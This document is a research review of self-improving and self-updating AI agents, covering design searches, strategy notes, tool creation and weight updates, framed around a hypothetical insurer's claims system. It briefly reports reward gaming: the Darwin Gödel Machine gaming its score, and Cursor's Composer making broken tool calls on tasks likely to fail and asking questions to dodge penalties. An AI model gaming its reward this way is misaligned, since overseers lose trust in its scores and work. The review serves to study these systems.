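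Picking the highest scorer from dozens of agents also tends to inflate its score, because luck often contributes to the top result. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best agent solved 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it solved 30.7%. The original agent scored about 14% on both. Even so, much of the improvement was real. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved harness solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks and the original solved 19.0%.

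Keeping an archive of earlier agents also helped. Twice in the winning agent's line of descent, a child did worse than its parent but led to better agents later. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder, and the results were worse.

A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Group-Evolving Agents* that a similar run with newer models costs about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot, mostly for testing the agents.

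Weng and colleagues tried to get more out of each run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a useful tool invented on one branch of the family tree never reaches the others. Their method selects two parents at a time and lets both learn from each other's code changes, logs and failures. It ranks possible parents by

score = success rate × √novelty

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from those of its four most similar rivals. An agent with a 50% success rate and a novelty of 0.36 scores 0.30. It ranks above one with a 60% success rate and a novelty of 0.16, which scores 0.24.

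This method reached 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for the paper's version of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both methods used the same models, produced the same number of agents and cost about the same, so the comparison is fair on compute. This method's best agent combined eight of nine useful tools that had appeared during the runs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had five.

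The comparison with hand-built agents is much weaker because the agents ran on different models. OpenHands scored 71.8% on SWE-bench and Aider 52.0% on Polyglot, both using GPT-5, while the evolved agents ended up on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Weng and colleagues switched to that model from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through, so the rise from 20.0% to 71.0% on SWE-bench is partly due to a better model. The harness also contributed, since the evolved version always beat the original on the same model in separate tests with several models.

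*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) avoids this problem by using one model throughout the search. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parent agents by how well all their descendants have done. The new system changes the evidence an agent sees before it edits itself. Earlier systems showed an agent one failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task.

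Liu, Liu and colleagues argue for this with a simple model of an agent with L parts, d of them faulty. Each task needs k parts to work, so the chance of success is ((L − d)/L)^k. With 20 parts, four of them faulty, and tasks that need three parts each, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%. When one task fails, any of its three parts could be the cause. If a second task fails for the same reason and shares only one part with the first, that part is probably faulty. They also ran a simulation in which the new method performed better, but they had assumed that comparisons lead to better repairs.

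The benchmark results are therefore more persuasive. On Polyglot, the method raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a relatively small open-weight model, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the model. The same harness scored 96.9% when transferred to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu, Liu and colleagues also point out that their small model beat GPT-5, but GPT-5's score comes from a public leaderboard, not a run with the same amount of compute.

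### Improving the improver

An agent that gets better at programming could also get better at redesigning itself. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving agents, use the word *improver* for whatever proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes to a system. In a simplified version of their notation,

new version = improver(current version, feedback)

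In *recursive self-improvement*, the improver changes along with what it improves, and the changed improver produces the next round of improvements. If the improver stays the same, the process is ordinary optimisation, however often it repeats.

A series of better agents does not show that a system is getting better at improving agents. A system that tries random changes and keeps the best results can find better agents for a while without getting better at choosing changes. Liu, Feng and colleagues also distinguish better performance on tasks from a better ability to produce further improvements.

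In Meta Agent Search, the agent that designs new agents stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent edits its own code, so it can change part of the process that improves it. It cannot change the archive rules, the method of choosing parents or the tests, all of which people wrote. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue that editing one's own code is a programming task, so an agent that scores higher on programming should also be better at editing itself. This is plausible, but repairing a fault that someone has described is easier than deciding which new feature an agent needs.

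More direct evidence comes from a variant of the experiment in which the original agent made all the edits. It produced good improvements early on, but progress soon tapered off, while the version whose agents edited themselves kept improving. This suggests that the later agents were better editors. A stronger test would give the first and last agents the same weak program to improve, with the same budget, and compare the results.

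Weng and colleagues found that their agents improved faster later in the run, and suggest that this was because the agents had accumulated more useful ideas to combine. But the switch to a stronger model also happened late in the run. The rival method had the same upgrade and gained less, so sharing experience probably helped, though the result does not show that the improver itself got better.

Some systems change more of the agent that makes the improvements. The Self-Improving Coding Agent uses the best agent so far to edit the next version, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure for making changes, and gains have been reported for both in more than one domain, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey from July 2026, describes Gödel Agent as modifying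 its own code while it runs and presents the Huxley-Gödel Machine as an approximation to Schmidhuber's ideal.

Liu, Feng and colleagues regard reliable recursive self-improvement as a goal not yet reached. An agent can misread its feedback and change the wrong part, and a later change can undo an earlier gain. Current systems can clearly improve their own harnesses on tasks with good tests. The evidence that they also get better at improving themselves is limited, and none of these experiments shows improvement that keeps accelerating.

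### What a benchmark score leaves out

These searches depend heavily on how agents are scored. Hu and colleagues used a single measure of performance and acknowledge that cost, speed and robustness matter too. They also note that many tasks have no single correct answer to score against. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call benchmark gains "necessary but insufficient", and warn that repeated self-modification could amplify problems that a benchmark does not measure.

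If the insurer scored designs by the accuracy of their payments, the search would ignore whether customers understood the letters or had to wait too long. A human designer would probably consider these things without being told. A search tries dozens of designs and favours whatever raises the score, including tricks that do not improve the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine gamed its score in a separate experiment.

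The score also doesn't measure how hard the winning design is to maintain. The best agent that Weng and colleagues evolved for SWE-bench had 9,663 added lines of code, and they warn that such changes can become hard to understand. If the insurer's engineer has to read thousands of unfamiliar lines before every change, the search has replaced one kind of configuration work with another.

Writing the test cases may be a bigger problem than paying for the search. Running a new search for each of the insurer's five monthly changes would cost a total of $1,500 at Meta Agent Search's price and $65,000 at the price of a SWE-bench run. The lower figure compares well with the cost of 60 hours of an engineer's time. But on 1 June there are no settled claims under the new policy form, so someone has to write realistic examples, including slow leaks, and work out the correct payment for each.

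In every system described here, people still supply:

- The tasks. Researchers chose the programming problems and exam questions, and the insurer would have to choose or write claims that represent its future work.
- The score. People decide what counts as success and how much accuracy is worth in money or time, and they provide the correct answers or the tests.
- The permitted changes. AFlow can alter prompts and the order of steps, while the Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agent's code but not the underlying model or the rules of the search.
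- The budget. People set the number of rounds and choose the models, and Weng and colleagues also decided when to switch to a stronger one.
- The decision to release. Zhang, Hu and colleagues kept their agents in sandboxes and did not use them in real software development. At the insurer, someone would have to decide whether a good test score was enough reason to let the new system pay claims.

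## How do agents learn from their own work while in use?

A design search needs test cases with known answers, and on 1 June the insurer has none for its new policy form. But a claims handler rejects wrong payments, and an agent that makes online updates can use those rejections to change itself while it continues to settle claims.

### One turn of the loop

In their survey of safety research, Chen and colleagues describe online updating as a loop. In a simplified version of their notation, A is the agent system, including its weights, memory, tools and workflow:

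1. Act. The system works on a goal g and leaves a trace of its steps, τ = act(A, g).
2. Receive feedback, f, on the result.
3. Propose changes. The system turns the trace and the feedback into a set of candidates, Δ = propose(A, τ, f).
4. Select one candidate, δ, or none.
5. Commit it, which produces a changed system, A′ = commit(A, δ).
6. Act again, with A′ in place of A.

Selecting a change involves judging separately how useful it looks and whether the system has permission to make it. Chen and colleagues point out that success on one task is evidence that a change is useful, but does not give the system permission to use it everywhere.

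Suppose the insurer's engineer has not yet touched the system, and the policy lookup agent may write its own notes and scripts. On 2 June, the system asks the handler to approve $7,500 for the burst pipe. This time she rejects the payment and comments, "Water damage from 1 June has a $1,000 deductible." The trace shows that policy lookup returned $500 and that the payment agent subtracted it from $8,000. From the trace and the comment, the agent proposes three changes:

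- subtract $1,000 from every water claim
- subtract $1,000 if the damage happened on or after 1 June, and $500 if it happened earlier
- send every water claim to the handler

The agent selects the rule that depends on the date, because always subtracting $1,000 would underpay everyone whose pipe burst in May, and sending every claim to the handler would give her too many to review. The harness saves the rule, and that afternoon policy lookup applies it to a $3,000 claim that the handler never sees. Her earlier correction by hand fixed only one payment, so small claims like this one stayed wrong.

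The rule becomes a skill on a later turn. After 30 water claims, the traces show that policy lookup compares the same dates each time, and that it twice used the day the customer reported a leak instead of the day the leak happened. The agent proposes a short script that takes the type and date of the damage and returns the deductible. The harness runs the script on claims the handler has approved, then stores it. From then on, the agent calls the script instead of working through the rule.

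The handler's comment made this easy. If she had only clicked "reject", the agent would have learned that something was wrong, but not whether it was the amount, the recipient or the letter. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents whose weights stay fixed, distinguishes these two kinds of feedback. The weaker kind shows only whether the work was right or wrong, as when a customer confirms that a problem is solved. The stronger kind gives the right answer after the work is done, as in an expert review or a policy ruling.

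*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when an agent observes a problem, proposes a change, adopts it and first reuses it. Adopting a change early prevents the next mistake sooner but relies on less evidence. The insurer's agent adopted its rule after one comment, while the script waited for 30 claims.

Few studies cover agents that learn from the judgement of people such as claims handlers. Of the 108 methods for coding agents that Zhou and colleagues examined, 99 learn from the results of running code and only five from human judgements. Claims work has fewer automatic checks than programming, so the source of feedback for each kind of update matters.

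### Written strategy notes

The simplest lasting change is a note that the model reads before its next task. Some systems have a model rewrite all the notes after each task, which can erase most of their content. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) describes this happening to a system called Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps such as email. By step 60, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent without notes.

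ACE edits individual notes instead of rewriting them all at once. A model call named the Generator does the task and marks which notes were helpful or misleading. The Reflector reads the trace and extracts lessons. The Curator turns the lessons into short notes, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or done harm. An ordinary program then merges the new notes into the list and removes near-duplicates, so no single model call can erase the rest of the list.

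ACE updates its notes after every task. On AppWorld, its feedback is whether the agent's code works or fails when run. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, the plain agent averaged 42.4% across the benchmark's measures, Dynamic Cheatsheet averaged 51.9%, and ACE averaged 59.5% when it started with notes from training tasks. Starting with no notes, ACE averaged 56.1%, a gain of 13.7 points over the plain agent without anyone supplying correct answers.

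ACE had mixed results on two financial tests. On Formula, which involves calculations, it raised accuracy from 67.5% to 78.5% without being given the correct answers. In FiNER, the model labels items in financial documents with one of 139 categories, and a wrong label produces no error message. Learning without the correct answers lowered accuracy there from 70.7% to 67.3%, while learning with the correct answer after each question raised it to 76.7%. The insurer's small claims resemble FiNER because a payment with the wrong deductible also goes through without an error.

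ACE finished its run on FiNER in 92 minutes for $2.90, while Dynamic Cheatsheet took 18 hours and cost $17.70. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has an agent revise the procedure for writing notes as well as the notes themselves. Its method reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs. Training accuracy is measured on the tasks the agent learned from, so it is weaker evidence than accuracy on new tasks.

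When no correct answer is available, another model can grade the work. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has a language model read each request and trace and decide whether the agent succeeded. The system then extracts strategies from successes and warnings from failures. Each strategy or warning has a title, a one-sentence description and the lesson. For a new task, the harness fetches the most relevant items and adds them to the agent's instructions.

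On WebArena, a test of web browsing, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 40.5% of tasks without memory, 44.1% with the better of two rival memory methods and 48.8% with ReasoningBank. ReasoningBank also reduced the number of steps per task from 9.7 without memory to 8.3. On the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified, it raised the success rate from 34.2% to 38.8%. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised the success rate on WebArena's shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%.

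The judge labelled only 72.7% of the shopping tasks correctly, but its errors did surprisingly little harm. Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% and found similar success rates, although a perfect judge did best.

But the simulated judges made their mistakes at random, whereas a real judge can make the same mistake every time. A judge that had only the old policy form would mark every $500 deductible as correct, and the agent would save the error as a successful strategy. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which agents overrated their failed attempts and then kept retrieving them. Correcting the ratings raised accuracy on a database test from 54.0% to 56.9%.

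### Tools made on the job

A model may not follow a note correctly, whereas a program carries out the same steps each time. *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with no tools and writes them in Python as it needs them. Its workflow and prompts stay fixed.

For each question, a manager agent checks whether the existing tools are enough and, if not, asks a developer agent to write another. An executor agent then works on the question. If it finds that it needs another tool, such as a program to read a certain type of file, it pauses until the developer has written one. The system handles questions in batches, usually of 16. After each batch, one model call groups tools that do similar things and another merges each group into a single tool, so several programs for reading web pages might become one.

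The feedback is whether a tool runs or produces an error, so getting it doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the question. This feedback does not show whether the tool's output is true. For example, a script that wrongly returned a $500 deductible for June would still run without an error.

With Gemini 3 Pro, the system scored 73.5% on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, compared with 56.6% for the model with web search and a Python interpreter. On the financial test FinSearchComp, it scored 65.0% compared with 49.9%. The gain was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where it scored 48.0% compared with 45.8%. Li and colleagues took most of the comparison scores from other publications, so the conditions may have differed.

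A better-controlled experiment used GPT-5 on 200 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The comparison agent could write and run Python but could not keep its programs.

| | No saved tools | Saved tools, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40.0% | 51.5% |
| Tool calls that ran successfully | 81.8% | 99.1% |
| Cost per question | $0.71 | $0.65 |
| Total time | 41 minutes | 220 minutes |

Saving tools improved accuracy at about the same cost, but the whole run took five times as long. The learning agent had to finish each batch of questions before it could use the tools from that batch on the next one, whereas the comparison agent could work on all the questions at once. With batches of two questions, the run took more than 33 hours.

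The agent wrote 97 tools for all 2,500 questions on Humanity's Last Exam. When Li and colleagues moved those tools to two Chinese-language tests, the agent needed no new ones, while an agent that started without any tools wrote 13 for the first test and 16 for the second. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points on the first test and 0.9 points on the second. Each test has only 100 questions, so the reduction in new tools is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

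Li and colleagues track when the library is complete by dividing the number of tools created so far by the number of tool calls so far. If an agent has written 50 tools and made 1,000 calls, the ratio is 0.05. At 60 tools and 3,000 calls, it is 0.02. They compare this ratio to the loss that engineers monitor while training a model, but the ratio measures only reuse, so it would also fall if an agent called the same faulty tool every day.

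In a separate check with the library frozen at several points, accuracy rose sharply between 10% and 40% of the way through the questions, then levelled off.

### New goals and code

In each of these systems, people set the agent's goals. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (Robol and Giorgini, 2026) lets the agent add goals as well. It starts from a standard design called BDI, for beliefs, desires and intentions. A BDI agent updates its picture of the world, considers its possible goals, commits to one and carries out a plan. The paper adds a separate module that uses a language model to rewrite parts of this design.

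The module activates when the agent perceives something it cannot interpret or use with its current knowledge and goals. It can then change how the agent represents what it perceives, add a goal with a policy for when to pursue it, and write code for the necessary actions. The agent tries the new behaviour in its environment and keeps it only if it works.

At the insurer, the new form's exclusion of leaks lasting more than two weeks could trigger such a change, because no agent has a goal that concerns how long a leak lasted. The module might add the goal of finding out, then write code that searches plumbers' invoices for dates.

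Robol and Giorgini tested a prototype in a simulation inspired by Deliveroo.js, a delivery game with several agents. The prototype started with a written description of the environment and a few basic commands, but no goals, and it found workable goals and wrote code to pursue them. It had trouble keeping useful behaviour from one version to the next, and became less reliable as the environment grew more complex. Robol and Giorgini give no success rates and no comparison with a fixed agent, so the experiment shows that the idea can work but not how well.

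It is also fairly easy to see whether a behaviour works in a delivery game. But if the insurer's module added the goal of refusing more claims for slow leaks, the savings would look like success even if some refusals were wrong.

### Changes to model weights

An agent can also change the model itself. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, describe SEAL, which teaches a model to write its own training material. When a new passage arrives, the model writes a "self-edit", usually a list of facts that follow from the passage. The software then trains the model on that list:

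θ′ = train(θ, self-edit)

where θ stands for the old weights and θ′ for the new ones.

The model first has to learn which self-edits work. It writes several for each practice passage, and the software trains a separate copy of the model on each one. The software then tests the copies with questions about the passage, without showing them the text, and rewards the self-edit that produced the highest-scoring copy. This stage requires questions with known answers, but afterward the model can write self-edits for new passages without such questions.

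Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on passages from the reading test SQuAD.

| Training material | Correct answers without the passage |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the untrained model's own notes | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| SEAL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so the insurer could not count on its model learning the deductible just from training on the new policy form. SEAL did much better, but the updated model still got more than half the questions wrong. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could understand when given the text. For a fact such as a deductible, fetching the form is therefore a better choice.

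Taking in new passages also gradually lowered the model's scores on earlier ones, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Learning to write good self-edits is slow because testing each one takes 30 to 45 seconds. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage require 500 tests, or roughly four to six hours if run one after another.

A newer method, *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), learns from ordinary conversation by using whatever happens after the agent acts, such as a user's reply or an error message. A judge model reads this feedback and votes on whether the action was good, bad or neither. If a reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns the correction into a short hint.

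The software adds the hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely the model would then have been to choose each token of its answer. Training moves the model towards those probabilities even when the hint is absent. The two kinds of feedback enter one formula:

total loss = loss from the votes + loss from the hints

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this total. Votes are available after almost every action but contain little information, while hints are rarer and more specific. The system updates the weights after every 16 examples while the agent keeps working.

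Wang and colleagues tested the method with three simulated users: a student who wanted homework that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. They counted the sessions before the agent met each preference without a reminder. When the three users shared one model, the method took an average of 10.3 sessions, compared with 14.5 for the memory system Mem0. With a separate model for each user, the figures were 15.0 and 15.1, so changing the weights had almost no advantage. The preferences were also simple matters of style. For example, the teaching assistant accepted any grading response of at least 100 tokens.

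Cursor already uses feedback from real users to retrain Composer, the model in its code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs a set of tests before releasing the new version. The company's own comparison, run on live users doing real work, found modest gains, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits staying in the code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

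Composer also learned some bad habits from the feedback. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Engineers had to find these problems and change how they calculated the reward.

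### Cost, speed and reversal

The insurer could store the new deductible in any of these forms, but some would make the change harder to inspect and undo than others. The costs and times below come from different tasks, so they give only a rough sense of scale.

| What changes | Cost and speed | Readability | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | $2.90 and 92 minutes for a whole test (Zhang and colleagues) | Anyone can read them | Edit or delete the note |
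| Tools and skills | $0.73 to $1.78 per question, with new tools ready during the task (Li and colleagues) | A programmer can read them | Remove the program and whatever depends on it |
| Goals and code | No figures from Robol and Giorgini | A programmer can read them, but the effects are harder to predict | Restore the earlier goals and code |
| Weights | 30 to 45 seconds to test one self-edit (Zweiger and colleagues); about five hours for a new Composer (Jackson and colleagues) | Nobody can read the change directly | Restore a saved copy of the model |

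A note costs little to write, but the model has to read it every time it is relevant. Changing the weights costs more at first but adds nothing to later prompts, so it pays off only after enough uses, as a design search does. Suppose a note costs ten cents to write and adds 0.2 cents to each claim, while retraining costs $200. Retraining becomes cheaper only after about 100,000 claims, and the insurer may well have changed the form again by then. Software can also reduce the cost of long notes by reusing earlier processing of the same text. In a test with GPT-5.1, this cut ACE's input costs by 82.6%.

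Even readable notes can take a long time to review. The AppWorld experiment produced 18,282 tokens of notes, or roughly 14,000 words, which would take about an hour to read for a person who also has claims to approve. ACE's numbered items and counters help because a reviewer can start with new notes and those the agent has marked as harmful.

Deleting a note may also leave its effects in place. If the insurer's rule turned out to be wrong, deleting it would not remove the script the agent had based on it. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which agents' performance rose and then fell as they accumulated skills. Removing the original bad skills recovered only part of the loss, because later skills had inherited their errors. To undo a change fully, the insurer would need to know what the agent had built from it.

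When an agent learns by updating its model's weights, restoring Monday's copy of the model removes a bad update from Tuesday, but also every good update since Monday. With a new version every five hours, going back one day could discard several good updates. SEAL uses a technique called LoRA to train a small set of additional weights, which developers can store separately from the original model. This makes the original easy to restore, but it doesn't let developers find and delete a single wrong fact in the additional weights.

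These differences help explain what companies have built into their products. Zhou and colleagues list 14 coding products with documented ways of keeping changes. Thirteen can update memory, skills or similar material, three can change parts of the harness, and none is documented as changing the model's weights based on a particular user's project. Cursor's retraining does not count because it combines feedback from many users into one shared model.

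Some of these products keep and revise their own skills. Zhou and colleagues, citing the makers' documentation, report that Nous Research's Hermes Agent creates skills from its experience and later updates them. Letta Code revises its memory and keeps successive versions of its skills, making it easier to return to an earlier one. Google's Gemini CLI drafts skills from past sessions, but they take effect only after the user approves them.

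## Do self-updating agents cope better when conditions change?

On 2 June, a self-updating policy lookup agent can save the new deductible after one rejected payment, while a fixed agent keeps subtracting $500. But the insurer's engineer would correct the fixed agent's mistake within a day or two, and the insurer still has claims from May to settle under the old form. A quick response to the new rule therefore doesn't show that the self-updating system is better overall.

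Zhou and colleagues count a stored change as progress only if using it later makes the agent more capable, reliable or efficient. They recommend testing this by comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy under the same conditions, on tasks neither has learned from, and reporting what got worse as well as what improved. Without such a comparison, gains from extra attempts, extra computation or familiarity with the test cases can look like learning.

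### A fair test

The insurer could replay several months of claims, in their original order, to three identical copies of its claims system, with the new form arriving on 1 June. One copy would stay fixed, engineers would maintain the second and log their hours, and the third would update itself. All three would have the same limit on computing, and the third copy's updates would count toward it. After the change, the insurer would score each copy on claims that use the old form and claims that use the new one.

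*Adaptation speed* is how many new-form claims a system settles before it reaches a chosen standard, such as 18 of the last 20 correct. *Retention* is its accuracy on old-form claims after the change minus its accuracy before. *LifeMem* (2026) uses a similar measure called backward transfer, where a negative result means that later learning has damaged earlier abilities. *Transfer*, called forward transfer in *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025), is how much better a system does on a new task than a system with no earlier experience. The results below are invented.

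| Invented result | Fixed | Maintained by engineers | Self-updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation speed (new-form claims needed) | Never reaches the standard | 60 | 25 |
| Later accuracy on new-form claims | 40% | 94% | 96% |
| Accuracy on old-form claims, before and after | 92%, 92% | 92%, 92% | 92%, 80% |
| Retention | 0 points | 0 points | −12 points |
| Accuracy on the first storm damage claims | 70% | 70% | 76% |
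| Transfer, compared with the fixed system | – | 0 points | +6 points |
| Hours of staff time | 0 | 12 | 3 |

The self-updating system adapts fastest and is the most accurate on new-form claims. But if half of the claims still use the old form, it gets only 88% right overall, compared with 93% for the engineers' system. Months later, when only 5% of claims use the old form, the self-updating system leads by 95.2% to 93.9%. A test that scored only new-form claims would have ranked it ahead of the engineers' system from the start.

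### Learning over a series of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It has six series of tasks, each with hidden regularities for an agent to discover. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns more for using fewer. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

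Asawa and colleagues ran each system both with its earlier experience and starting afresh on every task. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

On the database questions, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 8.2 out of 40 without experience and 22.1 with it, a gain of about 44% of the points still available. Across all six series, the best of 12 combinations of model and memory method averaged a much lower gain of 25.4%. That combination simply kept the whole history of its work in the model's context.

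Five of the combinations used the same model, GPT-5.4, which makes the memory methods easier to compare.

| Memory method with GPT-5.4 | Average gain | Average cost of running all six series |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex, a coding agent that compresses its history | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps numbered strategy notes | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
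| A notepad that the model rewrites | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

ACE did well in its developers' tests, but here it cost the most and gained little. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems, though it only tied with Mem0 when the model was GPT-5.4. Each series also had at most 120 tasks, whereas the insurer could not fit years of claims into a model's context and would eventually need a way to choose what to keep.

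Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first task after a change separately from the gain on later tasks under the same conditions. ACE, and GPT-5.4 with its whole history, gained almost nothing on those first tasks. They improved with repeated practice under one set of conditions, but little of what they had learned carried over to the next. Agents also often held on to early beliefs that feedback had shown to be wrong.

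In the poker series, experience sometimes made the agent play much worse. The agent played 120 hands against a computer opponent that changed its style of play four times. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) when it started fresh on every hand, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. Five of the 12 combinations did worse with experience, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

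In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more consistent benefits when the rules did not change. GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.7 worked through 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare, ordered from easy to hard. They received feedback after each task and could write or revise skills. These agents did better than agents that started afresh on each task in 14 of 15 combinations of model and field. The average gain was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1.

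Skills contributed little to this gain. In three fields and with the two newer models, agents scored 0.469 when they started afresh, 0.585 when they kept their history and feedback, and 0.582 when they also maintained skills. Skills tended to help on tasks with one exact answer and hurt on open-ended ones. The insurer might therefore benefit more from a stored procedure for calculating deductibles than from one for writing to upset customers. GPT-4o accumulated more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, so a growing skill library is poor evidence that an agent is learning.

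*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers newer models. Its 120 tasks come from professional work, and each has five levels that build on one another. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and it keeps its notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 42.2% of levels with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt at failed levels, it passed 47.7%. The median improvement across 17 systems was 5.3 points.

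That improvement combines the benefit of feedback with the benefit of a second try, so it does not measure lasting learning. The paper acknowledges that measuring the value of retained knowledge would require another run in which the agent's memory was reset before each task. With two attempts, the median system passed the first level on 62.5% of tasks and all five levels on 8.3%. This steep fall does not show that agents failed to learn as they moved through the levels, because a system with a constant 60% chance of passing each level would complete all five only 7.8% of the time (0.6⁵).

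### Skills written by agents and by people

An agent that maintains itself has to write instructions at least as useful as those a person would write. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SkillsBench* on 87 tasks in eight fields, from cybersecurity to office work. The human-written instructions, called skills, had to cover a class of problems without giving away the answer to any one task. An automatic test checked whether the agent had succeeded.

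Skills that people selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. On three of those combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before each task.

| Model and harness | Change with human-written skills | Change with the agent's own skills |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
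| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The agents would have done better without writing any skills. Li and colleagues found three causes in the records of the runs: agents never opened some of the skills they had written, writing skills took effort away from the task, and some skills were wrong but written with confidence. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, an earlier version of the study found a much smaller average loss of 1.3 points.

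The SkillsBench agents had no earlier attempts to learn from. As *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out, they wrote each skill after seeing the task and used it immediately. The policy lookup agent, by contrast, wrote its deductible script after 30 claims. The SkillsBench result shows that models are bad at writing useful procedures on demand, which is different from deriving them from experience.

Automatically written skills seem to work much better when software can test and revise them repeatedly. *Skill∞* (2026) presents a method of this kind that scored 60.7% on SkillsBench, compared with 56.4% for human-written skills, 45.5% for no skills and 42.9% for skills the agent wrote without this process. This is the best evidence so far that automatically written skills can match those written by people. However, the method's own developers ran the test, and their method built knowledge specific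 to each task, while the human authors had to write for a general class of problems. A fairer comparison would give people the same chance to test and revise their skills.

The 60.7% is also not directly comparable with the 50.5% in the original study, because SkillsBench has changed between versions. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that even tasks that stayed in the set sometimes have new instructions or skills.

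Good skills can lose their value as a library grows. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) mixed the human-written skills with distracting ones from a collection of 34,000, and success rates dropped substantially. Length also matters, since compact skills in SkillsBench raised success by 19.0 points and the most comprehensive ones by only 0.7. An agent that adds a paragraph after every mistake could gradually lengthen a useful skill until it barely helps.

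### Forgetting, overgeneralising and interference

SEAL's scores on earlier passages gradually fell because of catastrophic forgetting, a problem researchers described in neural networks in 1989. A network uses the same weights for many tasks, and training on a new task adjusts them to reduce errors on that task alone. If the insurer retrained its model only on June claims, nothing in the training would penalise it for getting May claims wrong. A common remedy is to mix old examples into the new training data. Another is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small additional set.

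An agent with fixed weights can also lose an ability, even if every old note is still on file, because the harness may retrieve a newer note that looks relevant but misleads the model. *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with eight learning agents, all running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent attempted a chosen task, practised on five tasks expected to help with it, and attempted it again. It then worked through 100 more tasks, returning to the chosen one every 6 to 12 tasks. In some series, 70% of the tasks in between were expected to help with the chosen task, and in others 70% were expected to interfere with it.

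On programming tasks, all eight agents lost between 0.8 and 14.3 points on the chosen task when most of the work in between was of the interfering kind. The largest loss was for a simple system that retrieved the most similar past attempts without checking whether they were useful. Even when most of the work should have helped, five of the eight agents scored lower than they had after practice.

Experience did not reliably raise overall performance either. Across all the programming tasks, four of the eight agents did worse in both kinds of series than the same model without memory. The best agent, AutoSkill, improved on that model by 3.8 points when most tasks were helpful and 3.3 points when most interfered. On tasks that required several tools over a conversation, AutoSkill did slightly worse than the model without memory, so an insurer could not choose a method from its programming results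 alone.

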